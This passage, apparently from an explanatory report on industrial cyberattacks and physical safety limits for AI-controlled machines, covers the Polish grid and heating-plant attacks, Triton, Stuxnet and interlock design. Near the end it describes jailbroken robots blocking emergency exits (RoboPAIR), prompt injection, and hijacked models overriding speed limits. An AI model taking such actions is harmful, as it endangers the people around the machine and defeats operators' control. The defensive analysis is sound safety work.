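The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but losing communications does not in itself stop a generator, as The Record points out. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but it found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. That contradicts the minister for digital affairs, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who said in January that the country came "very close to a blackout", according to Antoniuk, in *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. CERT Polska's finding deserves more weight because it rests on an analysis of the farms' capacity.

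Polish grid operators typically require farms to communicate with them over a serial link, which joins two fixed devices and carries only control messages. An intruder at a farm can't easily use such a link to log in to the operator's computers, so this rule may have helped protect the operators' control centres. CERT Polska describes no break-in to those centres, but this is weak evidence that the rule worked, because the attackers may not have tried.

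Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why small energy sites are attractive targets. They are numerous, cheaply built and dependent on remote access, and many are too small for security regulations to cover. Their standard designs let an attacker reuse a successful method at other sites. A fleet of identical delivery robots would have similar features.

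#### The large heat and power plant

Intruders were inside this company's network between March and July 2025, and someone broke in again late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people. The intruders copied the company's password database and were particularly interested in computers whose names contained "scada", a common term for supervisory control systems.

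The company had a jump host, as recommended, but its VPN accounts required only a password, and the VPN's web page gave some users shortcuts with the jump host's login already stored in them. An intruder with one of those users' accounts could open the jump host without knowing its password. The attackers also added a firewall rule that let any traffic through to one device. They gave the rule a name resembling that of an institution already in the settings and turned off logging for it.

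On 29 December the attackers sent a wiper, a program that destroys data, to the company's computers. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but another security product, which monitors what programs do, detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. ESET, which makes the product, counts three versions of the wiper that day and thinks all three failed. ESET has a commercial interest in this account, but CERT Polska's account of the block agrees with it. The attackers also overwrote parts of some server disks by hand.

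The attackers had left scripts on the manufacturing company's firewall that sent them an administrator's password every week, so changing passwords would not have been enough to remove them. After a break-in of this kind, the owner has to rebuild the firewall from a trusted copy of its settings.

#### The smaller plant

At about 7 a.m. on the same day, the steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The staff assumed that a contractor doing maintenance had made a mistake. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the company reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because of the date and needed more than three months to find the cause.

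The attackers entered the plant through a PLC with a built-in mobile modem, which exchanged data with the electricity grid operator. The modem's SIM card belonged to a private mobile network that the operator managed and that could not be reached from the internet. The industry regarded such networks as isolated. The plant's firewall was not breached, and its logs showed two rounds of failed login attempts from inside the plant's network.

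CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route back to one of the wind farms, whose mobile router was on the same private network. The router had a serial link to the remote terminal unit, as the grid operator required. But the operator had no rule about how the router should be administered, and a second cable connected it to a segment behind the firewall that the attackers controlled. Nobody had configured the private network to keep its members apart, so the attackers could contact any of them from the router. On 18 December they began to search the network and found the heating plant's PLC, which still had its factory password. That PLC was connected to the supervisory computers and to the segments with the process controllers, so it gave the attackers a way past the plant's firewall.

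The attackers spent the next week exploring, and on Christmas Day they connected to three of the plant's controllers. Starting at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, they ordered the controllers to stop, and set passwords on them so that the staff could not restart them. This was a takeover, unlike what happened at the wind farms. They also reset ten pieces of network equipment and gave them unreachable addresses. Their attempt on some motor drives failed because they looked for the login page in the wrong place.

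The staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs, and customers never lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. The attackers then damaged the PLC they had entered through so badly that it would no longer start, and wiped the wind farm's router and firewall. Investigators traced the attackers' route using the mobile company's records and the router's event log, which the router's older software kept through a factory reset.

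A private mobile network is safer than the open internet, since the attackers needed a compromised member before they could use it. But the heating plant could not control who the other members were or how well they protected themselves. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known attack by this route, and warns that the same configuration was common in Poland and is probably common elsewhere. The agency wants network operators to block traffic between members, and plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless they can verify its security. That means putting a firewall between the modem and the rest of the plant that allows only listed traffic, and making no administration pages reachable from the modem's side.

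#### Who did it

CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers behind the attacks largely matched those used in earlier cases by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The FBI has linked this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

ESET attributes the wiper with medium confidence to a different group, Sandworm, because it resembles a wiper that Sandworm used in Ukraine. Sandworm is commonly identified as a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU. CERT Polska also noticed similarities with Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to settle the matter. Dragos blames Electrum with moderate confidence and, according to SecurityWeek, regards it as related to Sandworm but not always the same.

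These accounts are compatible because ESET does not know how the attackers got in and allows that another group may have done the early work. Government attributions agree with CERT Polska's evidence. In July 2026 the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributed the attack to Centre 16, and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blamed the same unit for sabotage at Polish heat and power plants. The British statement also says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska's report describes the half-million as heat customers. CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant, though the attackers' route through one of the wind farms suggests they were the same people.

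The attribution matters mainly for planning. If CERT Polska is right, a group that had mostly gathered information moved on to destroying equipment, so defenders have reason to take seriously even an intruder who has only watched so far.

### A mobile network and a Jeep

In 2015 the American researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee by exploiting two similar weaknesses. The car's entertainment system was connected to Sprint's mobile network, which let its devices contact one another, so a Sprint device in one city could reach a car in another. A chip between the entertainment system and the message bus for the engine, brakes and steering was supposed to let the entertainment system read some messages without sending any. But the entertainment system could replace the chip's software, and the chip did not check where the new software came from. Miller and Valasek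 replaced it and sent their own commands.

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut a Jeep Cherokee's acceleration on a motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. In a car park, they disabled its brakes. Sprint then blocked the device-to-device traffic that had made the attack possible, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. CERT Polska recommended a similar block for private networks 11 years later.

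In the Jeep and at the Polish wind farms, the device that enforced the boundary accepted changes from the side it was meant to keep out. A one-way gateway avoids this because its hardware enforces the limit. Where a firewall or a chip enforces the boundary instead, its owner should be able to change its settings only from the protected side or over a separate cable. The same rule applies inside a robot. If the computer that runs the AI model can rewrite the motor controllers' software, whoever takes over that computer can also take over the controllers and override any speed limit they were meant to enforce.

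### Checking that the separation exists

All the Polish sites had some separation, but an accurate diagram of the smaller plant could still have left out the wind farm. Owners therefore need to test their network boundaries.

The least risky test is to record the traffic that crosses each boundary for a few weeks and compare it with the permitted list. Any traffic not on the list means that either the list is incomplete or something is wrong. Recording does not disturb the equipment, whereas an active search of the network can crash old controllers and should wait for a planned shutdown. The owner should also compare the firewall's current rules with an approved copy stored somewhere else. That comparison would have exposed the rule with the misleading name at the large heat plant.

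A stronger test is to put a laptop in each zone and try to reach the next. The tester should also start from places the owner doesn't control, such as the integrator's login or a SIM card on the same private network. CERT Polska recommends including these networks in penetration tests. A SIM card on the mobile bill that nobody can match to a device may belong to a forgotten modem. It makes sense to repeat the tests after every contractor's visit, since connections can be added for convenience, as the second cable on the wind farm's router probably was.

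There is no good count of the attacks that segmentation has stopped, because failed intrusions rarely make the news. Evidence of how well it works comes mostly from cases where it failed and from tests such as Booz Allen's, in which firewalls and segmentation slowed AI models but often did not stop them. Segmentation is still worth the money because most intruders look for easy targets, but an owner should not count on it to hold for months against someone who has chosen that plant.

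### AI services that need a connection

Many AI systems, unlike a conventional pumping station, can't run for years without contacting their manufacturer. A model too large for the machine runs in a data centre, so the machine has to send it pictures and wait for answers. Fleet software directs each robot, and the maker collects training data and sends back new versions. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now arrive with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. A plant that has closed its outside connections could therefore gain a new one by buying a replacement part. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

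#### Sending data out

For models that only need data, the agencies recommend a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system gets no lasting access to the plant's network. Their guidance uses the example of a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. With a push-based design, a server inside the plant sends readings to the buffer network at set times. The model works on that copy and sends its prediction to the maintenance staff, who decide whether to order a new bearing. In the usual alternative, a pull design, the vendor's service would log in to the plant's archive to fetch readings. It would need an account and a permanent route into the network, and anyone who broke into the vendor could use both.

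If the plant's boundary is a one-way gateway, a hijacked model can't send commands to the generator. It can still give bad advice, such as replacing a sound part or continuing to use a failing one, and a thief can still steal the exported data. But the staff have weeks to inspect the generator before acting on a prediction.

Starting a connection from inside the network is not enough to make a design push-based, because data can flow both ways once a normal connection is open. A robot that contacts its maker's cloud service and waits for instructions opens the connection itself, which many firewalls allow by default, but the service can then send commands back for as long as the connection lasts. For example, a researcher found he could command Shark's vacuums through the company's cloud. The owner should therefore ask what can come back over the connection and who can send it.

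#### Models that give commands

A push-based design, which sends data out of the control network without opening a way in, suits an AI system that only advises, because a person acts on the advice. If a model in a data centre steers a robot, sensor data must travel out to the model and commands must travel back, which a one-way gateway cannot allow. Delay is another problem, because a planner that runs ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each plan, including the trip to the data centre and back. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of operational technology (OT).

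The owner of such a robot can still narrow the return path, most effectively by running the model on the robot or on a server in the same zone, so that it works without a standing connection to the outside. Updates can then arrive in the buffer network, where staff check the signature and try the new version on one robot before installing it on the rest. This setup needs more expensive hardware and may require a smaller model.

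Where the model has to stay in the cloud, the robot can accept jobs from it rather than movement commands. The service might be allowed to send "take crate 14 to bay 3", and a conventional program in the warehouse would check that the crate and bay exist and the route is open before passing the job on. Someone who took over the service could send crates to the wrong bays, which is expensive, but could not drive the motors directly. This works for tasks that can be listed in advance. A robot that needs the cloud model to guide its hand around an unfamiliar object has to accept a much wider range of commands, so its owner has to rely on limits at the motors instead.

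Fleet networks also need to block direct messages between devices, a protection the Polish mobile network lacked. Robots from one maker often share a wireless network or a cloud service, and most of them only need to communicate with the fleet server. Blocking direct messages stops a hijacked robot from reaching the others through that network, though not through Bluetooth. But robots that work together, for example to lift a long beam, need to exchange positions quickly. They can have a channel that carries only positions, so that no robot can send another a command or new software.

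## Physical interlocks and independent safety limits

At the smaller Polish heating plant, the attackers got into the control network without breaching the firewall. Owners therefore have to plan for an attacker who already commands the controller. The protection from an interlock, such as the float switch in a water tower, then depends mostly on whether the attacker can change it too.

### Limits without a program

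In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a pressure vessel. If the disc covers ten square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve stays shut until the pressure inside is about 10 bar above the pressure outside. Then the gas lifts the disc and escapes. This limit depends on the spring and the disc, so an attacker can't change it even by taking over every computer on the site.

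Relief valves can be badly installed. Engineers have to size the valve for the largest flow the plant can produce, including flows no sensible operator would command, and the gas needs somewhere safe to go. An attacker could close a motorised valve between the vessel and the relief valve, so any valve there should be manual and locked open.

A hard-wired cut-out does a similar job electrically. A motor's power passes through a contactor, a heavy switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. That current also flows through a temperature switch on the motor. If the motor overheats, the temperature switch opens, the coil loses its current and the motor stops, even if the PLC is still commanding it to run. A broken wire in the coil circuit, a common fault, also stops the motor instead of leaving it unprotected.

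An emergency stop button usually opens the same kind of circuit, but on some machines it only sends a message to the main controller, which an attacker may have reprogrammed to ignore it. The wiring diagram shows which kind of button a machine has, though even a hard-wired one only helps if somebody presses it in time.

A spring or a single switch can't protect against every danger. A furnace can fill with unburnt gas if the flame goes out while fuel is still flowing, so its protection has to combine readings from flame, pressure and flow sensors. Plants use a safety instrumented system for this, a separate controller used only to shut a process down when it passes set limits. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that safety controllers are generally a type of PLC, built to a higher standard and designed to stop the process if the controller fails. But like other PLCs they run a program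 that can be rewritten, and attackers did this to a safety controller in 2017.

### Triton

The attack took place at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) and E&E News, an American energy news service, identify the plant as Petro Rabigh. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) states that nobody has confidently identified the victim. The plant's safety controllers were Triconex units made by the French company Schneider Electric. The malware became known as Triton.

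The attackers entered the office network through a badly configured firewall and used stolen administrator logins to reach the engineering workstations. Idaho National Laboratory dates the break-in to May 2017 or earlier. Jeffries and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant, which found that the intruders had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

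On 2 June the intruders accidentally tripped one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, but E&E News reports that they found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week, which gave the attackers two more months.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers shut the process down. Control-room engineers had seen nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which led them to the malware. The plant stayed closed for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

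#### Why the plant stopped safely

A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results in every cycle. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. Responders at the Saudi plant found that the controllers had shut the process down because the program code on the redundant processors had failed a validation check. The manufacturer designed this redundancy to catch hardware faults, but here it exposed an attacker's mistake.

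The attackers almost certainly did not want the shutdown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute linked to the Russian defence ministry. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, and that a fault triggered both shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations, but E&E News's sources also thought the attackers had meant to stay hidden.

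The safe shutdown is therefore weaker evidence for safety controllers than it first appears. The equipment failed safe, as designed, but if the attackers had written identical, working code to all three processors, there would have been no mismatch between them. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can work.

Disabling the safety system alone would not have caused an explosion. Dragos points out that the attackers would also have needed to know of a point in the process where losing that protection would cause damage and no physical safeguard would prevent it. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the first investigation, told a conference that the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. Nobody has established whether the attackers had a plan to cause either.

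#### The key switch

Like many Rockwell controllers, each Triconex controller has a key switch, and it accepts a new program from the engineering workstation only when the switch is in the "program" position. The plant had left switches in "program" during normal operation, and according to E&E News the attackers could overwrite only the controllers whose switches were in that position.

Schneider already advised customers not to leave the switch there, according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Nobody has published why the plant did, but convenience is a likely reason, because an engineer who leaves the key turned can make the next change from a desk instead of walking to the cabinet.

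The key switch mattered more than any software update could have, because the plant could have taken the controller out of program mode by turning the key, but could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about. Dragos initially wrote that Triton relied on no flaw in Schneider's product, but later analysis, which Jeffries and colleagues summarise, found that it used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told owners to remove the key and lock it away, and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

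On many controllers, software reads the position of the key switch, so the switch protects the controller only until someone alters that software. If a controller has spent months in "program" mode, someone has to reload its firmware and program from trusted copies before turning the key back can make it trustworthy again.

### What an interlock has to have to itself

The attackers in Saudi Arabia could reach the safety controllers from the plant's other computers. Many plants allow this because a shared network saves cabling and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens. Dragos describes several ways to separate the two, all less convenient than sharing a network. A firewall can let readings out of the safety network and block everything that would change a setting. This works only if the workstation that programs the safety controllers is also behind the firewall,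 so engineers have to walk to it, but they rarely need to because safety programs seldom change. A one-way gateway gives stronger protection than a firewall. A completely separate network is the safest, but operators then lose safety readings that help them run the plant.

The network is only one of the parts that the main controller and its interlock may share.

| Shared part | What an attacker could do | How to separate it |
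|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Falsify one reading and mislead both systems | A second sensor, preferably of another type, wired only to the safety system |
| Engineering workstation | Use one stolen login to rewrite both programs | A dedicated workstation in a locked room |
| Valve or motor switch | Command it open while the safety system tries to close it | A second valve, or wiring in which the safety system's signal always wins |
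| Software updates | Replace both programs with one file | Separate updates, accepted only after someone turns a switch on the machine |

Small sites often have no separate safety system, and the high-pressure cut-out may be a few lines in the same program that runs the pumps. An attacker who replaces that program also removes the limit, as in the altered programs that the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury found at American sites. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and researched with Siemens, traces how the CyberAv3ngers group went from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

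Software safety controls can fail without an attacker. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, left out much of the separate hardware that had blocked dangerous beams in its predecessor and relied on software instead. Programming errors then gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The older machine's software had a similar error, but its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

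A small waterworks can fix this without a refinery's safety controller by wiring a mechanical pressure switch into the pump's contactor circuit. The switch costs little, and nobody can change its limit over the network.

### Safety integrity levels and what they leave out

Engineers rate protective systems by safety integrity level (SIL), of which the international standard IEC 61508 defines four. For protection that has to act no more than about once a year, each level is a range of probabilities that the protection will fail when needed.

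| Level | Probability of failure on demand | At worst, fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor would pass its safe limit about once in ten years, which is 0.1 dangerous demands a year. A safety system closes the feed valve when this happens. The valve jams on average once in 100 years, and nobody notices until the annual test. By then a jammed valve has been out of action for half a year on average, so the chance of finding it jammed at any given moment is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. This falls within SIL 2. The expected rate of accidents is the product of the two figures:

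0.1 demands a year × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year

With the safety system, the rate is one accident in 2,000 years, compared with one in ten years without it. If the vessel also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the rate drops to 0.000005 a year, or one accident in 200,000 years. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. If one blocked pipe could disable both, the second would add almost no protection.

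These figures cover faults that happen by chance. Feng and colleagues describe this tradition of safety engineering as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. An attacker who can rewrite the safety controller can disable the shutdown, making its probability of failure 1, and then raise the pressure themselves instead of waiting ten years for it to rise. The accident rate from this cause then equals the rate of successful attacks. If the owner guesses that such an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the accident rate is 0.01 a year, 20 times the calculated figure. Buying a SIL 3 controller would leave the rate at 0.01 if the attacker could rewrite that one too. A relief valve that fails once in 100 demands would reduce it to 0.0001.

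Redundancy has the same limitation. If each of three processors has a 1% chance of being faulty and the controller follows the majority, the chance that at least two are faulty and produce a wrong result is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003. That calculation assumes the faults are independent, so it doesn't apply when an attacker loads the same altered program onto all three.

Since 2016, IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, has required owners to assess the security risks to their safety systems. This assessment is a judgement about attackers, and nobody has the failure records needed to turn it into a reliable number. An owner should therefore treat a safety integrity level (SIL) certificate as evidence that the equipment works and ask separately who can change it.

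### Distance, speed and force around robots

Factories traditionally kept industrial robots in cages and wired the gate so that opening it cut power to the motors. Robots that work beside people need other limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, covers several, including stopping the robot before a person gets too close and keeping any contact gentle enough not to injure.

#### The separation distance

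The first method needs a minimum distance between the person and the robot, called the protective separation distance. The specification adds up everything that can bring them closer before the robot has stopped:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The example below uses a robot arm that moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs 0.3 seconds to brake. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk.

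| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far an arm can reach in before the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
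| Zr | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.86 m |

A scanner that cuts the motors' power when anyone comes within 1.86 metres should therefore prevent a collision.

This holds only at the speed used in the calculation. If an attacker drives the arm at 2 metres a second, the same brakes need 0.6 seconds to stop it, and the required distance grows to 2.89 metres. The scanner still works as designed, but it reacts about a metre too late. The arm therefore also needs a separate speed monitor that cuts the power whenever it moves faster than 1 metre a second. The scanner and the monitor should both get their readings from sensors that the main controller can't alter. A heavier load can also lengthen the braking distance, so the arm needs a weight limit too.

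#### Force

For the second method, the specification lists how much force and pressure different parts of the human body can withstand. Speed matters most in a collision because energy rises with the square of speed. A 10-kilogram arm has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre a second and 1.25 joules at half that speed.

A robot's force limits are set for a certain shape of contact. A push of 50 newtons through a flat pad of one square centimetre may be harmless, but the same push through a blade edge of one square millimetre produces 100 times the pressure. A hijacked robot that picks up a knife can therefore injure someone while staying within its force limit. Where a robot handles sharp tools, it is safer to keep people out of reach.

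Where a safety limit is implemented matters as much as its value. The hardest limit to defeat is a motor too weak to exceed it, or a clutch that slips. A separate safety chip that cuts the power is nearly as good if nobody can update it over the network. The weakest limit is a setting in the robot's main software, such as obstacle avoidance on Unitree's Go2, because anyone who takes over that software can change it.

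### Overriding a learned controller

A scanner that cuts the power is crude protection for a machine that has to keep moving. Engineers can instead let the trained model control the machine and have a much simpler backup program take over when the machine approaches a dangerous state. In this arrangement, known as the simplex architecture, the backup is simple enough for its designers to prove that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of states. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the model's next command, and switches to the backup if it could not.

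For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup controller might brake. At 10 metres a second, with brakes that slow the vehicle by 4 metres a second every second, stopping takes 12.5 metres. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the model could accelerate the vehicle to 10.3 metres a second while covering another metre. Braking from the higher speed takes 13.3 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the backup controller while at least 14.3 metres remain.

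The proof covers the monitor and the backup controller, which engineers can read line by line, so it holds whether the model made a mistake, obeyed a roadside sign or came from an attacker. It depends on the brakes working as assumed, so it fails on ice unless the designers allowed for ice. It also fails if an attacker can falsify the measured distance or rewrite the monitor. An owner should therefore run the monitor on separate hardware, with its own sensor, and check both as carefully as a safety instrumented system.

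#### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. A control barrier function applies a gradual limit instead. The designer writes a function, h, that is positive when the machine is in a safe state, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A program then permits only commands that satisfy this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large, so the machine may approach it quickly. Near the boundary the machine has to slow down, and at the boundary, where h is zero, h may not fall. A machine that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality therefore never crosses the boundary.

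For a robot that has to stay 1 metre away from a person, h can be the distance between them in metres minus 1. With α at 0.5 per second and a distance of 3 metres, h is 2, so the gap may shrink by up to 1 metre a second. At 1.2 metres it may shrink by only 0.1 metres a second, and at 1 metre not at all. In every cycle, the program takes the speed the model outputs and passes on the closest speed that satisfies the inequality. At 3 metres, an output of 0.8 metres a second would pass unchanged.

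The mathematics guarantees safety only if a permitted command always exists. If the person at 3 metres walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 0.6. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the inequality. The robot must also be able to brake hard enough. With α at 5 per second, it could be 0.4 metres from the boundary and still approach at 2 metres a second, but it would then have to slow down by 10 metres a second every second, which many robots can't do. Designers have to choose h and α to suit the real machine, and this is harder for a walking robot with dozens of joints than for a cart that moves along a line.

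A barrier function limits the movement itself, unlike a check on a model's written plan. This helps when an instruction with no harmful words leads to a dangerous movement, a problem that Feng and colleagues describe. They propose measuring a robot's controllability by how often it satisfies its barrier functions and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. A barrier function still relies on sensor readings, so false laser range readings could make a person seem farther away than they are.

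### Why a language model should not be the safety system

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn against letting language models make safety decisions for operational technology. They say the models may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can mislead operators with plausible but false information. They add that AI systems may fail to meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that auditors may be unable to trace how a model reached a decision.

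Prompt injection is another reason not to use a language model as an interlock. A relief valve does not read text.

Despite the warning, the guidance leaves room for some AI in safety functions. According to the guidance, it is expected that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This shift needs care because a learned threshold can drift and may have no single number to test, whereas an engineer can test that a cut-out acts at 12 bar. It is safer to keep the fixed limit and let a learned system trigger an earlier stop.

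The same rule could apply to language models in robots. The model may request a stop, but it should be unable to cancel or delay one. A misleading sign could then halt the robot needlessly, but could not keep it moving towards someone. RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans, does not quite meet this standard because a language model writes the constraints it enforces. It would be reasonable to use RoboGuard in addition to limits at the motors, but not in place of them.

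The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to conventional automation or manual control. A conventional program should compare the AI's performance with these thresholds, since a model that has gone wrong may also assess its own performance wrongly.

### What the limits do not stop

A machine can do harm without exceeding any limit. RoboPAIR's target actions for robots included blocking an emergency exit, which a robot can do slowly and gently. An attacker who switches a pump on and off all night may wear it out, even if each start is allowed. A warehouse robot can deliver the wrong chemical to a mixing tank while staying within its speed limit. Engineers can prevent some of these actions with further interlocks, such as a timer that stops a motor from restarting within ten minutes or a connector that fits only one kind of container, but only if someone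 has thought of the danger.

Other machines have no simple safe state. Cutting the power usually makes a bolted-down arm with brakes safe, but a humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, and a drone drops. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is itself in danger. These machines need to sit down, land or pull over under control, which requires working sensors, power and control software when the owner no longer trusts the main controller. The backup controller has to carry out this manoeuvre, so it is larger and harder to prove safe than one that only applies the brakes.

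Sensitive interlocks cause false stops, which can be expensive. The Saudi refinery lost nearly $94,000 a day in revenue during its ten-day closure. Stops can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant is one of its riskier operations. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit. If an interlock trips too often, staff may bypass it. Using three sensors and stopping when any two of them pass the limit helps, because a single faulty sensor can then neither stop the process nor keep it running.

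Attackers can also cause false stops. Dragos considered a plant shutdown the most likely aim of an attack on a safety system, because causing one takes much less knowledge than causing an explosion. A visible change to the safety controller may be enough, even without a real trip, because operators then have to stop the process until they can trust the controller again. Jeffries and colleagues argue that a plant with enough other protection, such as relief valves, barriers around tanks and safety logic built from relays, can accept the risk of running while engineers restore the safety system. This makes sense if the other protection covers every serious danger. Otherwise, restarting early could give the attacker the unprotected process that they failed to get the first time.

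Software updates are gradually weakening the separation on which all these limits depend. Manufacturers increasingly put speed limits, protective zones and emergency braking in software, since this is cheaper than hardware and lets them fix mistakes after delivery. They can correct a wrongly calculated separation distance in thousands of robots without making thousands of service visits. But anyone who can send an update could also remove the limits from all of those robots. One compromise is to let updates make a limit stricter over the network, but require someone at the machine to turn a key before an update can loosen it. The key then has to go back to "run", and an alarm stays on the operator's screen until it does.

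## Detecting false readings and abnormal commands

An interlock acts only when a machine reaches a limit, and an attacker may do harm for months without pushing the machine that far. Anomaly detection can raise an alarm earlier, when traffic, commands or physical readings depart from an expected pattern. But a detector needs trustworthy data, and in the best-known attack on a control system, the screens and software alarms got their data from the controllers that the attackers had taken over.

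### Stuxnet and the normal-looking screens

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that its heavier and lighter molecules separate. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovered Stuxnet, malware that takes over the kind of Siemens controllers that ran these centrifuges. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), Stuxnet contained two different attacks, which many accounts merge when they say that it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators watched recorded normal values.

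The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the valves, so the operators' screens and any software alarms received normal values. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this version to late 2007 at the latest. The attack affected six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant, so it could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious.

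The later version of Stuxnet, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges, which normally turn at 63,000 revolutions a minute. It ordered 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It did not replay old readings. While it ran, the controller's normal program was suspended, so the controller's memory still held the last speed from before the attack, and any screen that read this memory would have shown that speed. Because the speed is constant in normal operation, an unchanging number would have looked normal. Langner thinks the staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

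Estimates of the damage from Stuxnet are uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to work out that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. These centrifuges normally broke at up to 10% a year. With 8,692 installed, that would be up to about 220 every three months, so 1,000 within a few months was well above normal. But poor manufacturing could also explain the failures, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor drives that Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president admitted to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges.

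Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose. The same institute concluded in 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium, the Iran Times reported. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran in the end. The figure of 1,000 is therefore best read as the number of centrifuges Iran replaced. Stuxnet may have broken some, most or none of them.

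A monitor that gets all its data through a hijacked controller can show only what the attacker allows. At Natanz, the noise of the rotors did not pass through a controller, so an attacker could not use one to hide it.

### Watching messages and commands

*Cyber-Physical Microgrids* (2019), a work on small power networks, divides detectors into two types. Cyber-based detectors use data from computers and communication channels, while physics-based detectors use measurements of the physical process.

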